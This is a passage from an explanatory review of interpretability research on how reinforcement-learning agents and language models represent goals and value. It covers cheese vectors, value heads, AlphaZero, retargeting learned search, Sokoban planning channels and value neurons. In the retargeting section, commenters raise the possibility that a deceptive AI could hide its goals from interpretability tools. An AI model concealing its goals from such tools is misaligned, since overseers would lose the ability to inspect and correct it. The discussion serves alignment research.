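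### Changing what the mouse wants

Mini and colleagues showed convincingly that the cheese channels, the cheese vector and the top-right vector all affect behaviour. But the cheese channels fail the test of keeping the same meaning across scenes, because they track the cheese's position. The cheese vector also fails, because it stops working when the cheese is more than about two squares away. The top-right vector does better across large mazes but fails when transferred from a small maze to a large one.

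The team did not run a devaluation test. They could have trained a copy of the network further, with a 10-point penalty for touching the cheese and a reward for reaching another object. If channel 55 still peaked at the cheese, and setting its activation at a point to +5.5 now made the mouse avoid that point, the channel would encode a location. If the peak disappeared or changed sign, the channel would depend at least partly on what the mouse pursues.

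If the peak disappeared, the result would need careful interpretation, because further training could also have changed the channel's function. Training one network with both a green and a red light, as described earlier, would keep the weights the same in both conditions, but the channel might then respond only to the light's colour.

A quicker comparison would use another of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which trained with cheese only in the top right square and never goes out of its way for cheese. If it also has channels that track the cheese's location, such channels can exist in a network that does not pursue cheese. Finding no such channels would be less informative, because its training never required it to track the cheese.

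To show a double dissociation, a researcher could train a probe to read the cheese's position from a later layer and then subtract the cheese vector. If Grietzer is right, the probe should no longer be able to read the position. The researcher would then need a different edit that stops the mouse from going to the cheese but leaves its position readable by the probe.

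## What does an agent's value estimate reveal about its goals?

The cheese channels follow an object around the maze. A value estimate, which rises and falls with how well the agent is doing, sounds much more like a motive. As a formula, the value of a state s under a policy π is

V^π(s) = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a mouse is certain to reach a piece of cheese worth 10 points in four steps, with no other rewards. The value is then

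0.9⁴ × 10 = 0.6561 × 10 ≈ 6.56

A reward of 6.56 points right now has exactly the same value. So does cheese worth 9 points that is three steps away, or a 90% chance of the 10-point cheese in three steps. The number mixes how large the reward is with how likely and how near it is, and nobody can recover these separately from the number alone. (Some agents avoid the mixing by storing successor features, which keep what the agent expects to meet apart from what it is worth.)

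Watching the value along a whole route helps a little. If it rises from 6.56 to 7.29 to 8.10 as the mouse approaches the cheese, an investigator can work out the discount factor. But cheese that is certainly there and worth 10 points gives the same values along the route as cheese that is there half the time and worth 20.

The value also depends on what the agent will do, whatever its reasons. If a mouse only wants to reach the top right corner, but a 10-point piece of cheese happens to lie four steps ahead on its path, the correct value is again 6.56, the same as for a mouse that is running for the cheese. Conversely, two policies with the same goal can have different values if one is clumsier. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) warns for this reason that a value estimate fitted to an expert's results may be wrong for a policy that only approximates the expert.

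### A yardstick for training

Many game-playing agents, including those of Langosco and colleagues, learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value head or a separate network that does the same job. After each batch of play, training adjusts the critic to reduce

(critic's estimate − discounted reward that actually followed)²

The actor learns from the advantage, which is the discounted reward minus the critic's estimate. In this example, the critic's estimate is 6.56. If the mouse finds a shortcut and gets the cheese in two steps, the discounted reward is 8.10 and the advantage is +1.54, so training makes those moves more likely. If it takes six steps, the discounted reward is 5.31 and the advantage is −1.25, so training makes those moves less likely.

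The critic's estimate serves as a baseline that is subtracted from the reward the agent receives. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an engineering paper that uses such a method, includes the standard proof that subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the average policy update unchanged. The probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1, so the subtraction's effects on them cancel out on average. A critic whose estimate was 100 points too high in some state would make learning there noisier without favouring any action. In practice the critic has more influence than this, because most methods also use its estimates of later states in place of rewards not yet observed, and errors in those estimates can bias the actor's updates.

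An ordinary actor-critic agent doesn't need its critic after training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) discards it before deployment. In *EVOL* (2026), a system that recommends sequences of lessons, the critic receives a running record of how much the learner has mastered, but the policy never does. Even a very large critic can be used only for training. *T1* (2026) trained a language agent alongside a separate critic of the same size, 122 billion parameters.

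An investigator could therefore multiply such a critic's output by −1 after training without changing the agent's behavior, so the output doesn't determine what the agent does. Features the critic uses still might, because in many agents the policy and value heads share most of their layers, and a coin feature in a shared layer could feed both. To show that it does, the investigator has to trace the feature to the policy head; showing that it affects the value estimate isn't enough.

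The two heads can favor different behavior, as they did in the CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The agent went straight through the wall, as described earlier, although an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back.

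This agent's value head suggested that its goal was the wall, but the agent went elsewhere. This is a single agent in a modified game, and the value head may just forecast poorly beyond the wall because it was never trained on that side. Even if the forecast was poor, the agent did not act on it.

### When the estimate helps choose the move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The program's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the result, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Training reduces the squared difference between v and the results of games the program plays against itself. There is no discount, so a win in 50 moves counts as much as a win in five. But v can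 be the same for positions that a player might want to distinguish. A value of 0.2 could mean a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, or a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of drawing.

Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations. In these simulations, it favours moves that it has tried less often, to which its network assigns a high probability, and that have led to positions with a high value estimate, v. It then plays a move according to how often it chose that move in the simulations. The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that v provides the value of the positions where a line of search stops, so the program needn't play every line to the end.

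Changing v would therefore change AlphaZero's moves. If an engineer passed −v to the search, the search would favor positions that the network rates as losing, although the move probabilities would still bias it toward good moves. She could get the same effect by leaving v alone and rewriting the search to favor low values. The two changes together would cancel out.

This makes v a forecast that the search uses to choose moves. The forecast is equally accurate whether the search favors high values or low ones, and the preference for high values plays the role that w played in the toy mouse. AlphaZero's motive, if we want to use the word, consists of the estimate and that preference together, so it depends partly on code outside the network. If someone runs the same network without search and plays its most probable move, v has no influence on the choice, just as a discarded critic would have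 none.

Some designs give the value estimate more control over behaviour than AlphaZero does. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) removes the actor and generates actions directly from the critic, so the value estimate has to steer behaviour. An investigator who finds a value head needs to know how the agent uses it before inferring anything about the agent's goals.

### What raises AlphaZero's estimate

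In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied the network without search. They first trained linear probes to read chess concepts from its 20 layers, using positions from 100,000 human games. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written evaluation function, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board, on a network with random weights, and on random labels, which no probe could predict.

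Many concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, became much easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In a longer 2021 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues report that a probe predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward.

The probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish's formula counts a queen that is still on the board, because a separate part of the program works out the captures. AlphaZero's activations seem to already reflect the coming capture.

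So far this is a map of what the network registers, like the maps of CoinRun and Othello. To connect it with value, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict v from the concepts:

predicted v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the score for one concept, each w is a weight the regression finds, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total to between −1 and 1. The first concepts were piece counts, so c₁ might be the number of White's pawns minus the number of Black's. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights settled close to the values chess players use, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook about five and a queen about nine.

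These weights describe what tends to win at chess. Any good forecaster of chess games would need something like them, so they don't show what AlphaZero wants. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) obtained very similar numbers without looking inside the network. It predicted the results of AlphaZero's games from the piece counts alone, and found that a knight was worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5.

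The same study estimated piece values for several chess variants, using AlphaZero games played under each variant's rules. The values were quite different in four variants that let pawns move more freely, although checkmate still won the game. They stayed similar to those of ordinary chess in a variant that counted stalemate as a win instead of a draw. If piece values recorded an ultimate aim, we would expect them to change more when the definition of winning changed than when the pawn moves did. However, stalemates may be too rare for the new definition to matter much.

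How much a weight in this regression changes the value estimate depends on the rest of the position. Suppose each pawn's worth of material adds 0.1 inside the tanh. An extra rook raises v from 0 to 0.46 when material is level, but only from 0.72 to 0.89 when the player is already a queen up. *PAWN* (2026) encountered this effect when it measured pieces by deleting them and recording the change in a chess engine's evaluation. Its values for knights and bishops matched an established system, but those for rooks and queens were much too low. It suggests this is because once a player has lost a minor piece, further losses change the expected result less and less.

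McGrath and colleagues also regressed v on broader concepts at different points in training. Material (the overall worth of each side's pieces) and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became important only from about 32,000.

This order matches how the program played. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed mainly to its better grasp of material. He thought the next version, from 64,000 steps, was better mainly at judging king safety. The value estimate and the play evidently developed together, as one would expect when the search uses v to choose moves and the policy is trained to imitate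 the search. But this parallel development doesn't show which concept caused which improvement.

One concept, imbalance, had almost no weight at the end. It is Stockfish's adjustment for the mix of pieces each side has. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the two heads. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence even of what affects the value head's output.

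All of this evidence is correlational, as McGrath and colleagues stress. They point out that interventions are difficult in chess because concepts depend on one another. For example, moving a queen out of danger when it is pinned to its king exposes the king to check, which changes several other concepts too. Editing the activations instead could produce network states that never occur in play. The regression also covers only concepts people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* has since searched the network for concepts that human players lack.

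### Judging a position and choosing a move need different information

More generally, a value head is a poor guide to what the policy pursues because value can differ between situations where the best action is the same. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of a platform game called Ninja. Both begin with essentially the same scene, and the best move is to the right, toward a goal worth 10 points. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the values at the start are 9.76 and 9.51.

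The agent can't see the end of the level from the start, so the critic has to estimate the level's length from other cues. The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background, so a critic can learn to assign a higher value when the background is black. An investigator who checked which parts of the picture raise the value estimate, as Hilton and colleagues did in CoinRun, could find that the black background does. But the agent has no reason to seek out black backgrounds, and its policy would work better if it didn't depend on them.

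Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured this difference across 16 games in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some agents whose actor and critic share layers and others whose actor and critic have separate layers. They then estimated the mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) between the activations and several other quantities. The table shows how separating the actor and critic changes these estimates relative to a shared network.

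| What the activations carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one state directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's representation specialised in which level the agent was in and how the game unfolds, and the actor's in what to do. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The most compact representation that still allows a perfect actor has two states, "accept this one" and "reject this one". The critic's equivalent has one state for each possible value, and the value depends on how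 many parts are left. The agent can't tell from the number of parts left whether the current one is defective, so a policy that received only the critic's representation could do no better than reject everything.

The second row of the table shows that the actor also gained information about value, which is surprising because it no longer shared any layers with the critic. Garcin and colleagues traced this mostly to the data. During training, the critic's estimates had steered the policy toward parts of the games where observations contained more information about value, and the actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. So a critic can have a lasting effect on what an agent habitually does, even if someone deletes the critic afterwards, and researchers would have to look for that effect in the policy.

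### A goal that keeps its value but loses its direction

Some agents receive their goals from outside, for example as a picture of where a block should end up, and compress each goal into a short code before acting on it. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a code can keep all the information needed to estimate value and still be useless for choosing an action.

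Their simplest example is an agent at position s on a number line, which has to reach a goal g by steps of +1 or −1. It loses one point for every step it spends away from the goal, so the best achievable value is

V = −(1 − γ^|s − g|) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a goal four steps away, V is −3.44 whether the goal is to the left or to the right. A code that stores only the distance |s − g| is enough to calculate V exactly, but not to choose which way to go. Storing the signed difference s − g also preserves the direction.

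Hyeon and colleagues call a code Z action-sufficient if, once the state S and the code are known, the full goal G adds nothing about the best action A. In terms of mutual information, this means

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

On the number line, if goals on the left and right are equally likely, the distance code leaves a gap of exactly one bit, which is the direction of the goal. The signed code leaves no gap. Value sufficiency is the same condition applied to the value instead of the action. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a value-sufficient code is action-sufficient only if it also distinguishes between goals that have equal value but call for different actions.

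They checked this in a 4-by-4 grid where an agent moves two coloured cubes, which is small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Success depended much more on the action gap than on the value gap. The agent tended to succeed with a code that kept only the directions to the goal, even though this lost information about value, and did badly with a code that contained only the correct value.

In harder simulated robot tasks, replacing goal codes learned by estimating value with codes learned by predicting actions raised the success rate from 1% to 28% on one version of a four-cube task and from 16% to 41% on a three-cube task. In the three-cube task, the value-based code did worse than using no compression (23%). On a two-cube task, however, a simpler method without goal codes reached 69%, compared with 42% for the action-based code. The value estimates rose reliably along good routes to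 the goal, as they should, so they did not cause the value-based code's poor results.

This is strong evidence that value information and action information can be separate, but a code that is sufficient for choosing actions is not by itself a motive. Like the toy mouse's record of the cheese, the signed distance s − g would be just as useful to an agent that flees from g. An agent can also act well without representing its goal. In the assembly line, the agent's most compact representation specifies only the next action, and a goal probe has to avoid mistaking that for the goal.

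### Testing a value head against the policy

A value head shows which perceived features raise or lower the reward the agent expects, under the policy and in the surroundings it trained with. This helps investigators find mistakes in training. The critic assigned a high value to the end wall regardless of the coin. Langosco and colleagues could have inferred from this that their levels did not separate the two, but not that the policy would run past both.

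To find out whether the policy pursues a feature, a researcher could compare the policy and value heads directly, by putting the coin on different sides of the agent and checking whether the probability of moving toward it rises along with the value. She could also freeze the policy and every layer it uses, then retrain only the value head in a version of the game where collecting coins loses points. Coins would then lower the new head's value estimate. An ordinary actor-critic agent would play as before, while an AlphaZero-style agent whose search used the new head would start to avoid coins. Anyone who reads a value signal from a language model's activations faces the same problem, usually without a labelled value head to retrain.

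## Can an agent's search be found and given a new target?

AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search, so an engineer can find the code that makes it favour positions with a high value estimate. If a network learned to search during training, the search's target would be somewhere in its weights or activations. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes finding and changing that target, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search".

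He assumes that a capable AI contains both a general-purpose search process and an internal concept matching what people want it to aim for, such as the user's intentions. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. This would remove the risk that training leaves an AI with a different goal from the one its trainers chose, though they would still have to choose a good one.

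A follow-up essay, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal in a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. A route planner does this for destinations. The essay points out that a planner looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a way from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using the same method and the same map with a different destination.

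### A map and a target

The proposal needs perception and motivation to come apart as cleanly as the planner's map and destination do. Suppose a mouse works out its route with

plan = search(map, target)

The map has cheese in the top right and water in the bottom left, and the target is "cheese". A researcher who wants the mouse to go to the water could change the target to "water". She could also leave the target alone and fix the cheese's recorded position at the bottom left. The mouse goes to the same corner either way, until someone moves the water:

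| Edit | Water in the bottom left | Water moved to the top left |
|---|---|---|
| Target changed to "water" | Mouse goes to the bottom left | Mouse goes to the top left |
| Cheese recorded in the bottom left | Mouse goes to the bottom left | Mouse goes to the bottom left |

Only the first edit retargets the search. Moving the new target after an edit is therefore a simple check on any claim to have changed an agent's goal, including the claim to have redirected the maze mouse.

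An AI may also run several searches, some of them to find out what is true. One commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of working out where a friend is. If researchers pointed such a search at the outcome people want, the AI might conclude that the outcome had already happened. In response to a related worry, Wentworth says researchers should retarget only the outermost search, the one that sets problems for all the others. To find it, they would have to know which searches serve the AI's picture of the world and which serve its goals.

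### Shortcuts that suit only one goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the systems people should worry about will contain a search like this. He sees the idea that they will as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Search also takes a lot of compute. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it has to start from a few good ones, and most of the intelligence may be in the process that suggests them.

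A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, illustrates the difficulty. It always explores next from the square with the lowest score, where

score = steps taken so far + estimated steps still to go

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a long corridor, with its old target five steps to the right and a new one five steps to the left. If a researcher changes the target but not the estimate, a step to the right scores 1 + 4 = 5 and a step to the left scores 1 + 6 = 7. The algorithm explores all the way to the old target before it tries a step to the left. This wastes little time in a corridor, but in a large maze the search might run out of time before finding the new target.

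Wentworth replies that a search can generate its own estimates by relaxing the problem. Ignoring the walls, for example, makes it easy to calculate the distance between any two points, whichever is the target. He expects many shortcuts to depend on the environment and not on the goal. He also disagrees that searching means listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be.

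Mark Xu, another commenter, thinks training will produce goal-specific shortcuts because they are so useful. If someone retargeted the chess engine Stockfish from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its rules for judging positions would no longer help and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Both contain accurate information about chess, but only about how each position bears on winning, so an engineer could not separate the knowledge from the goal and replace only the goal. Someone replied that such specialised systems would not be general AIs, which pose most of the danger. Xu thinks that even general AIs will be far better at some goals than others, so a retargeted AI could lose out to rivals that still have their original goals.

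Shah and Wentworth moved closer to agreement. Shah had been imagining an AI that consists of a single search for a single goal, which training would fill with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had in mind an AI that repeatedly calls the same search on new subproblems, so the search has to accept many goals. Shah saw no strong reason why retargeting should fail on that design, though he still expects real systems to rely less on search and more on what suits their training. Wentworth also thinks someone who fully understood the brain and could edit it could retarget an adult human, but that the result would pursue its one target with a single-mindedness that most humans lack. Shah expects that retargeting a human would not be easy.

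### Aiming at the right concept

The assumption that the AI has a suitable concept rests on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a critic, summarises it as the claim that some abstractions are natural enough for many different kinds of mind to converge on them. "Tree" may be one of these, but "human values" is a less clear case. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to find in an AI than "human values", and he expects that researchers will have to write the target in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made.

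Even a concept that roughly matches may be too vague, because training makes concepts only as precise as the task requires. Another critic compares the problem to that of an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before he decides whether to eat them. He probably cares about something closer to whether animals can suffer, but his idea of a soul doesn't settle which modern concept should replace it. A retargeted AI might behave well for a while and then, as it learned more, refine its target in a direction nobody intended.

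A vague concept is more dangerous as an AI's target than as part of its model of the world. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of what its user intends will sometimes predict the user wrongly, and further training can correct the error. If the same concept is its target, the AI will pursue something slightly wrong, and it can do so without making any wrong predictions.

Wentworth expects that researchers would need to retarget the search regularly during training, and he does not think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Commenters added that a deceptive AI might hide its goals from the tools used to find them. Researchers would also have to overcome the first-person problem, which is that it is hard to find an AI's own intentions by showing it things.

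### A network that learned to plan

The best experimental evidence on whether training produces search at all comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by reinforcement learning, with no programmed search and no model of the rules. They are recurrent, so they take their own earlier activations as input, and they run three layers three times before each move. In the comments on Wentworth's follow-up, Ivan Vendrov argued that recurrent networks are more likely to learn search than transformers are, the type of network behind most language models.

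*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that when a network has to wait before its first move, the plan that a probe reads from its activations becomes longer and more accurate. The benefit of waiting did not correlate with how many positions an A* search would have to explore, so the network probably searches differently.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read such plans square by square. One probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off a given square and in which direction, and another whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side. Both predicted far better from the network's activations than from the observation alone. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the arrows first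 followed an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read the agent's plan without a probe. Their network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that covers the level. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right if one is on that square. They call 59 of the channels path channels. When they erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

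They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. For example, if a box is on square 1 in a row of five squares and the target is on square 5, the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first activates "box right" at square 1, because it detects the box there, and at square 4, because it detects the target on the next square. Other weights then extend the plan one square at a time, forward from square 1 to square 2 and backward from square 4 to square 3, which completes it. Similar but weaker weights let a path turn a corner.

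Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The weights that extend a path also pass these negative values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route develop. In one level, a path grew backward from the target, turned a corner and hit a wall, and the network then switched to a route that worked. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels. It stopped the network from erasing the path in 85.1% of cases for channels that store moves far in the future and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

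If two routes remain, the path channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest dominates. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks they trained separately. They can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why its plan sometimes changes when an obstacle has a slightly different shape or the agent starts one square away.

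### Where the goal is in the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also compare the path channels' activations to a learned value function, because targets make the activations positive, obstacles make them negative, and the network chooses the route with the highest activation.

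This value differs from the reward in training, which included a penalty of 0.1 points for each step. If the activations measured expected reward, longer routes should have lower activations, but the researchers found no sign of this. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one is finished first. To test this, they started the network with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares to go. The network took the longer path. It took the shorter path when the longer one had three squares to go and the shorter one still had two.

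Someone watching the network play could usually predict its moves by assuming that it prefers short routes, but no activation represents this preference. The tendency to take short routes comes from how quickly activations spread. Even in a network that plans, then, some of what looks like motivation may have no representation for a researcher to edit.

The path channels are a plan for pushes that have not happened yet, so they are not quite perceptions, and they are not quite goals either. The plan depends on both. For example, a box may have to go right because the target is to the right, or because a wall blocks the direct route to a target on the left.

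The edits in these studies changed the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction to the first square of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent then took the long route, compared with random vectors of similar size:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
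|---|---|---|---|
| Route for the agent to walk | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Route for a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level. So in every success the agent still got all the boxes onto the targets, and its goal had apparently not changed. Marking the short route "never" has much the same effect as putting a wall across it.

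Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different move of their choosing 88.1% of the time by changing the channels for the movements of boxes and the agent, and 99.7% of the time by changing four channels that hold only the next action. These edits changed the agent's moves rather than its goal. In another experiment, they multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2. The network still pursued the same goal, but it could solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15.

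To retarget this network, a researcher would have to change what its backward paths start from. The weights that extend a path seem fairly independent of the goal, because they encode how a box moves when pushed, which a player would also need to know to gather the boxes in one corner. The goal enters mainly where target squares trigger positive activations. Suppose she painted one square blue and changed the weights so that backward paths started from blue squares. If the agent then took boxes to the blue square wherever she put it, she would have given the search a new target.

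But she might only have made the network misidentify blue squares as targets. She can check this using the eight channels that mostly mark where the targets are. If those channels still marked only the original targets while the paths started from the blue square, the edit would have changed the network's goal but not its map. None of these studies tried such an edit.

### Choosing between keys and a gem

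Sokoban levels give the agent only one kind of target. A later master's thesis extended the maze mouse experiments to Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The agent seems to have learned this order as a habit. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

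In the single-goal maze, some channels tracked the cheese's position. The Heist network mostly used the same channels for every object, with a different average activation for each object. Adding a constant to every activation in one convolutional layer changed which object the agent chose. When the constant was +4.8, the agent took the green key first 94% of the time, and when it was −5.8, the agent took the red key first 52% of the time. It could still navigate the maze.

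The agent may go for the green key because it wrongly registers the blue one as collected. This is a simpler explanation than a change of goal, though the result looks more like a change of goal than anything in the Sokoban studies. Activations in this layer are strongly negative at the start of a level, especially around places the agent has yet to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects each object. In one channel the average went from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the level, after the agent has collected the blue key. The thesis explains the switch to green in much the same way, but it has no firm explanation for why a negative constant leads to the red key.

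In another test, the researcher set the activations to zero over three arms of the maze, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of any chosen arm, whichever object was there. These channels seem to mark places still worth visiting, which is closer to motivation than a record of where the keys are. But a place stops being worth visiting when its key is gone, so the channels could also be recording which objects remain.

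A devaluation test could help to separate what the agent perceives from what it pursues. In this test, a light would show whether the agent needs the green key. If the activations around the key changed with the light while a probe could still read the key's position, they would depend on more than whether the key was there.

The thesis also reports probes trained to predict the agent's current target, the best of which was right 99.3% of the time. In normal levels, the next target is always the first remaining object in a fixed order, so a probe that could tell which keys were left would do just as well. Levels without locks would be a better test, because the agent sometimes breaks the order there and the remaining objects don't fully determine its choice. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers did not find separate features for the different targets.

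### Networks with a known goal

One way to look for a goal without guessing its form is to change it and see which weights change. In an early attempt, a researcher trained an agent on one reward until it knew its environment well and then trained it on another. He hoped that, since the agent already understood the environment, most of the later changes would be to its goal. To test this, he reversed them:

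reversed weights = first weights − (second weights − first weights)

If the second stage had only raised a weight like w from 0 to +1, the reversed agent would have w = −1 and would avoid whatever the second reward encouraged. The real agent mostly lost its ability to play. After further training restored some of that ability, the agent showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward.

His first reason was that the method assumes the agent works out its behaviour afresh from a map and a goal, whereas training may change the behaviour directly. His second was that it assumes reversing a change to the weights reverses its effect on the goal, which need not be true in a network with many interacting layers. He suggested training copies of the agent on many different second rewards and combining the changes, hoping that changes unrelated to the goal would cancel out. Even so, a researcher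 would have trouble recognising success, because nobody knows what a goal should look like inside a trained network.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI, who later co-wrote the Sokoban papers, proposed a way around this in a short talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (2023). Researchers would build small networks with a known reward planted in them, then check whether probes could recover it. They could then apply the successful probes to more realistic networks and use what they learned there to build better test networks. He expected to find candidate plans stored together with ratings of how well each one served the goal.

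It was very easy to find how his first test networks planned, and he came to think those networks were unrealistic, so he turned to Sokoban. The path channels partly match his expectation, since a path's activation helps decide whether the network follows it. But the Sokoban networks learned their goals in training, so researchers know only what earned the networks points and have no built-in goal to compare with a probe's reading.

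Chalmers found that attempts to probe for goals lacked independent information about what the goal is. A planted reward would supply that information. To rule out probes that only locate the cheese, though, researchers would need two networks with the same map, one planted with a reward for reaching the cheese and the other with a reward for avoiding it. They could then reject any probe that gave the same reading for both.

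## Do value and preference signals in language models show what the model wants?

A language model can solve a maths problem or fail to, and it will usually pick one of two tasks if a user offers both. In 2026, three groups of researchers reported signals inside language models that track how well the model is doing or which task it will pick, and called them value neurons, a value axis and a preference vector. Each signal could represent the text the model is reading, a forecast of success or a preference, and readers can't tell which from the name alone.

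### Predicting the right answer

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) studies models that solve problems step by step in writing. Each finished response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value of an unfinished response is the probability that the model will go on to reach the correct answer.

They read this value with a probe trained by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which compares each estimate with the one before it:

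error within the response = γ × estimate now − estimate one token earlier

error at the end = reward − last estimate

Training reduces the squares of these errors, with γ set to 0.99999. If the estimate is 0.4 after one token and 0.7 after the next, the error is about 0.3, and training moves the two estimates closer together. If the last estimate is 0.7 and the answer turns out to be correct, training raises that estimate toward 1. Over many responses, the final results influence the estimates for earlier and earlier tokens. Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe that learned to predict the result directly could rely on fixed features of the question.

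They then removed the inputs that the probe weighted least. The probe predicted about as well with 1% of its inputs as with all of them, and they call the units that supply those inputs "value neurons".

Before the model has written anything, the value neurons predict only moderately well whether it will answer correctly. Xu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question. For the smallest model, length was the better predictor on both sets. Some of what the probe detects at this stage may therefore be a description of the question, such as how hard it looks. At the end of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

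To find out whether a model uses these units, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained to reason using rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. It fell least in layer 2, to 37.0%, and most in layer 5, to 1.2%. When they zeroed the same number of random units instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%.

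They also checked whether the damage was limited to reasoning, by zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 and testing the model on other questions. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Questions | Unmodified model | Without value neurons in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC (science) | 82.2 | 66.2 |
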